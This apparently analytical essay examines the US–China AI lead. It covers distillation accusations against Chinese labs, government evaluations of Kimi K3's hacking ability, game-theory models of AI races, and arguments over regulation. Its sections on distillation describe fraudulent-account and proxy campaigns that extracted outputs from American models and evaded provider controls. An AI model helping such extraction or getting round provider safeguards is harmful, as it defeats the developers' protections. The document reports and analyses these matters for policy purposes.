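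Distillation is likely to improve some skills much more than others. An answer to a coding problem contains the whole solution, which the developer can run to check that it works. A record of an agent's work shows which tool it used at each step. Written-out reasoning teaches a method as well as a result, which is presumably why DeepSeek, as Anthropic found, asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers step by step. The weaker model will learn much less about tasks that the stronger one refuses to do, or that nobody thought to ask about.

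According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. The Artificial Analysis index weights these skills heavily, so a model distilled from Claude should look closer to the frontier on that index than on Epoch AI's broader one, as K3 did. But a model would show the same pattern if its developer had put most of its own effort into coding.

### The accusations and the replies

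In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In written testimony to that committee, Mahmood (2026) quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek and other companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. Later that month, Anthropic said it had identified more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

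Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These volumes are a poor guide to what each company gained. MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but MiniMax made none of the record-setting Chinese models discussed in the previous section. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and a few well-chosen exchanges may be more useful than many ordinary ones.

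In a memo on 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. In July he accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5.

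The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is not related to CAISI). The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes its claim that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that it lists 18 American models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot allegedly used for Kimi K2 and K3.

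Release dates limit what some of these claims can explain. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory describes a campaign that fed DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models and included GPT-5 among its targets. GPT-5 came out months after R1, so its outputs could have gone only into later versions of DeepSeek's models.

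The advisory also disputes the $5.6 million training cost quoted for DeepSeek's V3, because that figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld points out that the agencies gave no independent accounting. It also found no direct evidence in the advisory that the Chinese state directed the campaigns, which the agencies describe only as "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. In the translation that accompanies National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), it describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. The ministry also said that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it accused Washington of a double standard. It denied industrial-scale copying but defended distillation in general,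 which leaves open whether the named companies trained on American outputs at all. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and The Next Web reports that none of the six in the advisory answered requests for comment.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the advisory "provided no evidence". That seems too dismissive, since the accusation names companies, methods and target models, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic's post describes the account data without publishing it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in The Korea Times, still called the distillation claims "contested allegations" after the advisory came out.

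Even if every account belonged to the company that Anthropic named, the published evidence would not show how much weaker K3 would have been without outputs from American models. scaling01 thinks that distillation explains some of the progress of Chinese models but that its extent is unknown.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was much more confident. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said on the day of the advisory, as AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. His conclusion would follow only if Chinese models got all their ability from distillation. A developer can learn from several American models, add its own training, and end up ahead of each of them in some fields. K3 beat Fable 5 on some of Moonshot's tests.

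### Did safeguards keep hacking skill out of Kimi K3?

The evaluation of K3 by the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, seemed to offer indirect evidence of distillation. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. K3 completed the institutes' 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six and seven.

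Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI, while The Decoder took it as support for the accusations of distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with hacking, so training data collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them. A model trained on that data could match Claude at ordinary coding without acquiring its hacking skill. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so they measured abilities that a Chinese company could hardly have reached through a public account.

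GLM-5.2 fits this explanation badly, though the explanation is plausible. The September advisory accuses Z.ai of distilling American models too, so by the same reasoning its model should also be weaker in cybersecurity than in other fields. CAISI instead found that GLM-5.2's lag was about two months shorter in cybersecurity than overall. Z.ai may have trained the model separately in cybersecurity, but then Moonshot could have done so as well, and safeguards would matter less.

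K3's weakness in mathematics is also hard to explain this way, since American models do not refuse mathematics problems. CAISI had singled out the same two fields in November 2025, when it found only modest progress in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot may have concentrated on other skills, or its models may struggle with the hardest tasks in any field.

An ordinary lag could account for much of the gap on ExploitBench. American models had recently improved very quickly at this kind of work, and UK AISI had warned that the shorter lag of open-weight models did not show whether they would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In CAISI's report from early July, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. K3's score in the later report was not far below the first two. The comparison is approximate, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%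 in the July report and 24.4% in the later one.

The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they estimated its place on the overall cybersecurity trend from ExploitBench alone. However, a second evaluator, Irregular, reached a similar result. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but recorded no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks.

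K3's weakness is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Safeguards may have contributed, but an ordinary lag on the hardest tasks would also explain the mathematics results, so it is the better explanation for now. A stronger test would compare two equally difficult skills, only one of which American models refuse to demonstrate. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 can't be used for this, because it recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

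### Consequences for policy

A saturated test is too easy to measure the size of the American lead, so a gap of a few points on one cannot support a policy that depends on that size. Someone who read scores of 90% and 96% as near-parity might want to drop a safety rule for fear that China would overtake the United States. Someone else might reject a slowdown because the United States seemed to have no lead left to give up.

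Held-out tests reduce the risk of contamination, but they are hard for outsiders to verify. An American official deciding how to treat an American company can manage this problem. It would be much harder to manage in an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since Chinese officials have little reason to trust a score from a private American test. The two governments would need tests that both could check and that neither country's developers could train on.

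Defences against distillation could also distort the measured gap. The advisory recommends that American companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. A benchmark run can look like distillation because it too can involve thousands of similar prompts on a narrow subject. The agencies want companies to tell legitimate evaluators about any such change, but a company can do this only if it recognises them. If it doesn't, its model would score too low and the gap between the countries would look smaller than it was.

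If Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, a small gap doesn't show that they could keep up alone. Anthropic uses this point to defend chip export controls, arguing that people mistake extracted capabilities for proof that the controls have failed. The same dependence would mean that cutting off access to American models would widen the gap, and that an American slowdown might slow China too. The size of both effects depends on how much Chinese models gain from distillation, which nobody has measured publicly.

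The source of K3's abilities makes no difference to anyone using it or defending a network against it. In the government evaluation, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights. Even if American companies ended all distillation, K3 would keep whatever it had learned.

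## What a lead is worth and how fast it can be lost

Even a perfect measurement of the American lead would not show what the lead is good for. The arguments for racing and for restraint both depend on a theory of how competitors behave when they can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers have turned that theory into mathematical models, whose conclusions have less in common than either side tends to assume.

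### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

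A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options.

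- It can stay behind and hope that the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth just under s − Δ.

Overtaking benefits the follower only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, capped at 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later recovered it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

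With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.3 from overtaking and 0.25 from staying behind. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. Halving enmity to 0.25 raises that safety level to 0.2.

A leader can thus increase safety by widening its lead, and both teams can increase it by lowering enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But measures that widen a lead can also raise enmity. If they double a country's lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.25.

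At maximum enmity, the formula gives a safety level equal to the lead, so the leader gives up its whole lead to take precautions. Amodei's proposal to slow down by no more than the democracies' lead has the same form. At lower enmity, the leader can give up more than its lead because the follower takes precautions too. In the first example, the leader has a lead of 0.2 and gives up 0.4 of its score, while the follower gives up 0.2.

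Applying the formula to real countries requires converting a lead in months into the model's units, and no benchmark provides that conversion. A lead of 1 in the model is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save a developer 16 months, an eight-month lead counts as 0.5. If it would save only four months, the same lead counts as 2, and the leader can take every precaution even at maximum enmity.

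### When more information raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less about each other. They compared three cases, in which the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A larger μ makes capability matter more and corner-cutting matter less. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

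| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody's known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has little reason to cut precautions. A team that knows only its own capability cuts them if that capability is low, so a team that has cut precautions usually wins only when both teams are weak. When both teams' capabilities are public, teams that are close together cut precautions even if both are strong. The second row shows that public information can still be safer than private information when enmity and μ are low.

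Taken literally, the first row suggests that publishing the gap between American and Chinese models could make a close race more dangerous. But the result depends on the higher score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, using a number m for decisiveness, which is how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. If k is a team's performance (capability minus safety), its chance of beating a rival with performance k′ is

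1/(1 + e^(−m(k − k′)))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With m at 6, a performance advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. With m at 60, it wins more than 99% of the time. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Cutting corners is less tempting when it only slightly improves the chance of winning.

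The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public information can also be dangerous, as when the launch of Sputnik showed that a rival was close and started a race. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but do not test them, because we cannot observe what would have happened in the 1950s with better information.

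*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a conclusion much more favourable to openness. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain a slower pace that keeps AI level with safety research, and racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

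Fudenberg and Koh's equations give a condition for when two equally capable firms, starting level with safety research, would both do better by slowing down. The yearly rate of disaster in a race, suitably averaged, must exceed the extra profit growth from racing. If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and by 5% at the safer pace, the disaster rate must be above 5% a year. This condition counts only the firms' own lost profits, so firms that also cared about harm to others would accept restraint at a lower risk.

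However, each firm could still be tempted to break away. If firms can hide new models for a while, a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. These firms can respond to what they learn, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once. Information about a rival can therefore set off a rush when rivals have one chance to act, but can support an agreement when they can watch each other and respond. Continuing competition between AI companies looks more like the second situation, at least until one company is close to something it believes would end the race.

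### Followers who gamble

In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, the follower never wins, and widening the lead never makes the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe on GovAI's website, questions this. In their model, each state decides whether to deploy a risky technology at once or wait until it understands the technology better.

If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly close, it may gamble on a risky deployment because it could lose by waiting. In that case, the shared danger can fall when the follower catches up. Increasing a small lead to a moderate one could therefore make a disaster more likely when two countries are hostile. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because a state may respond by deploying a version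 it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea of the desperate follower. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), describes the game. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which gains one unit of progress, and unsafe development, which gains 1.5. Unsafe choices raise a company's own risk of a setback at the end. The race stops after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins the prize.

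The experimenters also calculated what would happen if each company had to choose either safe or unsafe development for the whole race. Both would choose unsafe development if an always-unsafe company's risk of a setback was below about 52%, and both would choose safe development if it was above 92%. Between those levels, each company would do best by matching the other's choice. But the setback hurts only the company that took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about a disaster that would hurt both.

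In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when a government would pause out of self-interest. Two states each choose to race, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Both race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, and both pause when they consider catastrophe much worse than losing. Under other conditions, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake.

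A pause can therefore be rational for the leader, but rivals will not always pause too. The outcome depends heavily on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be, not just on the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and polls, which may not reflect what governments would do. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

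### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both countries have been advancing at the same pace. The leader slows to a fraction f of its old pace, and the follower carries on as before. The follower then gains 1 − f months of progress on the leader every month, so the lead lasts

L/(1 − f) months

At half pace, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months and a four-month lead lasts eight.

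The follower may also slow down if it relies on the leader, for example through distillation. If a share d of the follower's pace depends on the leader's, the lead lasts L/((1 − d)(1 − f)) months. If d is one half, the follower slows to three-quarters of its old pace and the lead lasts 32 months instead of 16. If the follower instead sees a chance to catch up and speeds up by a quarter, the lead lasts less than 11 months.

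| Initial lead | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Months until level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 50% | 100% | 16 |
| 4 months | 50% | 100% | 8 |
| 8 months | 0% | 100% | 8 |
| 8 months | 50% | 75% | 32 |
| 8 months | 50% | 125% | 10.7 |

A leader can sustain a gentler slowdown for longer before it loses its lead, but the total delay is the same. Suppose it is eight months ahead of a follower whose progress doesn't depend on the leader's. It can stop for eight months or work at half pace for 16, and either way it will be eight months behind its original schedule when the follower catches up. If it wants to keep a two-month lead, it can delay by only six months.

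The delay makes AI safer only if safety work continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it does, at a rate that does not depend on how fast the firms develop AI. But some safety research may require studying the newest models, so a slowdown could delay that research too. Even during a pause, in their model, AI that is already ahead of safety research remains risky until the research catches up.

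An error in the estimated lead causes a proportional error in how long the leader could slow down before being caught. Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about Kimi K3's score, the lag could be about three to eight months, which would allow about six to 16 months at half pace. A follower that is already a quarter faster would close an eight-month lead in 32 months even if the leader never slowed down.

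### Finish lines and players

Armstrong's model has a finish line, after which the race is over. Without one, a country that falls six months behind may lose profits and influence, but it can recover. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model compete this way, earning more when ahead and less when behind. A supporter of racing who says that any loss of the lead would be permanent therefore needs evidence of a finish line as well as of a narrow gap.

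Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This doesn't fit AI very well, since companies that are behind release powerful models too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, the race became more dangerous, because each state benefited less from its own caution.

Roussel and colleagues also simplify by combining computing power, research progress and GDP into one gap, Δ. Kimi K3 was near the frontier in web design and far from it in hacking, so no single value of Δ describes its position. Someone applying a race model would first have to say what the race is for, because a race to sell coding assistants and a race to build cyberweapons could have different leaders and gaps.

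Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams always increases the danger when all capabilities are public. With μ and enmity both at 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five.

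In their model, what matters is a team's lead over the second-ranked team, which may be in the same country. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI released a model roughly as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview 16 days after Mythos launched. If Anthropic's main worry was OpenAI, an eight-month lead over China would not let it slow down safely. American companies could use the national lead to slow down only if they agreed to do so together or their government required it.

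### A decisive lead

The value of a lead depends most of all on what the winner can do with it. A decisive lead is large enough for a country to dominate its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues against a race, quotes the claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". One proposed route to such a lead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, the resulting better AI speeds it up further, and a lead of a few months grows into a huge one. If this happened, even a small lead at the right moment could be worth more than a large lead earlier.

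In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how such a lead could undermine nuclear deterrence. A country might use superintelligence to find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles or to build a reliable missile defence. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and other writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. New military ideas also have to go through procurement and production, which can take longer than the lead lasts.

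Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that leads last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the case for giving up safety rules for speed depends on a "durable lead assumption", the idea that an early advantage becomes permanent. The paper estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. American companies also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Chinese models nevertheless remained close to American ones.

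This is good evidence against the idea that money and chips automatically produce a lasting lead in ordinary AI models. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which would break with past trends. Distillation may also have helped Chinese models stay close.

A lead can be dangerous without being decisive. Rendall and colleagues point out that countries may act rashly in a crisis merely because they fear that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them. Armstrong's model does not include this risk, since the follower in it can respond only by developing AI less carefully. A government that announced that it intended to win a decisive lead could increase the danger even if no such lead was possible.

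### Which lead to measure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours an international halt to frontier AI. Its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher, lists several open questions about an American attempt to control AI development worldwide, including how to measure the American lead, how to keep it and how to turn it into a decisive advantage. The answers depend on which of at least four kinds of lead is meant.

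A lead in released models is the easiest to measure, and most published lags describe it. A lead in chips is a lead in the capacity to make and run future models. Estimating it would require counting working chips, adjusting for their quality, and finding out how much of their computing power goes into frontier training. If a country stopped training new models but kept building data centres, its lead in models would shrink while its lead in chips grew. It might then regain its lead in models quickly when training resumed, a possibility that the simple slowdown formula leaves out.

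A country leads in deployment if its companies, armed forces and public agencies use AI more widely and achieve more with it. It could do so with slightly weaker models if it adopted them sooner. Benchmarks provide almost no information about deployment, so measuring this lead would require data on use, output and military integration, some of which governments keep secret.

The lead in internal systems matters most to people who fear an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it. Measuring this lead would require access to unreleased models in both countries and records of how much they speed up research. A ban on releasing models would not stop that research, so the internal lead could keep growing while the public gap closed.

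## The argument that a narrow gap rules out domestic regulation

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that the country cannot risk it while China is so close behind. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until 2026, has made this argument repeatedly, as have OpenAI and several Republican politicians. The strongest form of the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

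1. The American lead over China is so small that a delay of some months could end it.
2. Regulation slows American developers by an amount that matters next to that lead.
3. Chinese developers face no comparable delay.
4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the regulation would prevent.
5. Therefore American regulation should be light, and any rules should be the same in every state.

Benchmarks bear only on the first premise. The conclusion calls for regulation that is both light and uniform, but the premises support only light regulation. The case for uniform regulation depends on a separate claim, that complying with 50 different laws would cost developers more than complying with one.

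### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

*Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) reports that President Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry on 27 January 2025, the day it helped wipe more than $1 trillion off American stocks. Trump was interested in the cost of DeepSeek's model, not its distance from American ones. According to Townhall, he called the news potentially positive because American companies could get the same result without "spending billions and billions". The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’* reports that in the same speech he mentioned revoking President Biden's AI rules the week before, a decision for which DeepSeek's success gave him a new justification.

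Sacks wrote that day that DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to rescind Biden's order. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same, and added "(Obviously not.)" But Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

In March 2025, OpenAI used DeepSeek to argue against state laws. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in its submission to the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The submission offers no measurement of that lead and describes the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model as "at best on par with several US models". Its most prominent figure on regulation is a count of 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures. OpenAI proposed that companies that volunteer to work with the federal government get relief from state laws, including laws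 on the security of frontier models. Google also asked for pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, a claim about the size of the ecosystem rather than the gap between two models. It also advised against giving federal AI money to states with burdensome AI rules.

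In June 2026, Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). After Kimi K3 topped Arena's front-end coding ranking in July with 1,679 points, he wrote that Americans might "watch our lead evaporate". ANI's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* also quotes him as favouring "addressing risks in a targeted way", so he was not arguing against all rules.

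Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is close to the lags of roughly five to eight months that CAISI and Epoch AI found for leading Chinese models in 2026. The first premise is therefore reasonably well supported if "small" means less than a year. The Arena ranking adds little support because it covers only one skill.

### The cost of regulation in months

None of these statements includes an estimate of how many months regulation would delay domestic AI development. Without one, nobody can tell whether a six-month lead is too small to absorb the delay. But we can work out how long the delay would have to be for the argument to hold.

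Suppose regulation slows American developers by some percentage while Chinese developers keep advancing at the old American pace. The table shows how long the lead would last at each end of Sacks's range.

| Slowdown | Progress lost per year | Six-month lead lasts | Nine-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 25 years | 37.5 years |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 25% | 3 months | 2 years | 3 years |
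| 50% | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |

Regulation would have to slow American developers by an eighth to end a six-month lead over China within a four-year presidential term. Paperwork requirements alone would slow them far less than that. But regulation would do more damage if China was already gaining. If Chinese developers were 10% faster than American ones, they would close a six-month gap in five years without any regulation, and in two and a half years if regulation also slowed the Americans by 10%.

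Sacks could reply that every month of lead matters, even if the lead survives. This position is coherent, but it makes the size of the gap irrelevant. If each month is equally valuable, losing one to regulation does the same harm whether the lead is three years or six months. A narrow gap strengthens the case against regulation only if something especially bad happens when the lead disappears or falls below a certain level.

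Premise 2 also covers rules as different as bans on data centres, federal approval of models before release, and state laws.

A ban on data centres could slow AI development directly by limiting the computing power available for training. *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*, a newsletter essay written after K3's release, uses the narrow gap to argue against such a ban. It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks the model race has reached "a sort of equilibrium" in which Chinese laboratories reproduce American capabilities within months. He concludes that Washington should pay attention to memory chips, data centres and electricity, because these determine who can supply AI to the world. This is a reason to oppose limits on data centres, but not a reason to oppose a rule that makes developers report accidents.

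Approval before release would delay each model by the length of the review. A one-month review would shrink the American lead in released models by one month in total, because developers could work on the next model during the review. A slow review could still eliminate the lead. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering government clearance for some frontier models, and that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. That agency aims to complete a standard drug review in about ten months, which is longer than the lead Sacks estimated.

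State laws are the hardest to assess because there are so many and most are not about frontier models. OpenAI's figure of 781 counts bills, not laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that opposes a patchwork of state rules, later counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. State AI laws cover subjects such as deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and workplace surveillance. A Texas law requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). A hospital's disclosure seems unlikely to delay the training of a new model at OpenAI or Anthropic.

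Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also concerns how quickly businesses use AI, not how quickly the best models improve, so even if it were right, it would not show that state laws help China catch up.

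### Evidence that rules can be cheap

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects premise 2 in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, and he draws much of his evidence from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The scheme cut authorisation time by 40%, and participating companies raised 15% more funding. A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation. In AI, IBM reports that adopting common standards for recording where data comes from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%.

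These examples make it less plausible that regulation must be slow, but they don't show how far a safety rule would set back a frontier developer. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's ordinary process, but not faster than having no regulator. IBM was reporting on its own programme, and clearing data is only one step in building a model. A carmaker that responds to pollution rules by inventing a better engine has a new product to sell, whereas two months of testing a model for dangerous abilities may only delay its developer.

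The record since Biden's order ended does not support Sacks's account either. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead grew over 2025 and then shrank between January and July 2026, all under the same administration. Chips, distillation and the timing of releases could all have affected the lead, so these changes can't isolate the effect of ending Biden's rules, and a change in the gap is poor evidence about regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar objection in *An open letter to David Sacks*, where he accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason.

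### One rule or fifty

The argument about a patchwork of state laws is easier to defend. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in May that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a time when innovation was critical to American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, has given the more concrete example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small companies will leave states where compliance is too difficult.

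These problems would exist even if China had no AI industry. A single strict law would solve them just as well as a single lenient one. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers says that pre-emption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonised national approach. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them.

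The size of the patchwork is also in dispute. Sacks described "50 different state regulatory regimes" in March 2026, but the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) counted only four states that had passed laws setting rules for AI across the private sector. His phrase is better read as a forecast, and not an unreasonable one, since more than a thousand bills were introduced in a year.

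### China's own rules

China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. They require companies to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to Abiri, the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. A delay of that length would have been enough to erase the American lead, by Sacks's lower estimate.

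Later reviews were quicker, and most of the leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the documents had a standard form. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The Chinese government had also softened the rules before they took effect. It dropped the draft's requirement that every service get a licence in advance, along with an accuracy requirement that developers could not have met.

Sacks was therefore wrong if he meant that China does not regulate AI. But the Chinese rules apply to products for the public and focus largely on content. A company can train a model and use it in its own research before seeking permission to release it to the public. The rules probably delay releases more than they slow development. They also do not guarantee precautions against the risks that worry American regulators, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Premise 3 is more plausible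 if it is limited to the claim that China does not impose comparable safety rules on frontier model development.

Experts disagree about the overall effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, calls the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed", and some analysts in China feared that they would slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's approach is strategically lenient and may give its companies a short-term advantage. Both could be right, since a government can control political content strictly and leave most other matters alone.

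Lehane's submission contains another version of premise 3, which does not depend on Chinese law. State governments can enforce their laws more easily against OpenAI than against a company in Beijing, so an American law would burden American developers more even if its text treated everyone alike. This is a real problem for rules about how companies train models, but a smaller one for rules about use, because an American hospital or bank must obey those rules whichever country's model it runs.

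### How each side's deregulation justifies the other's

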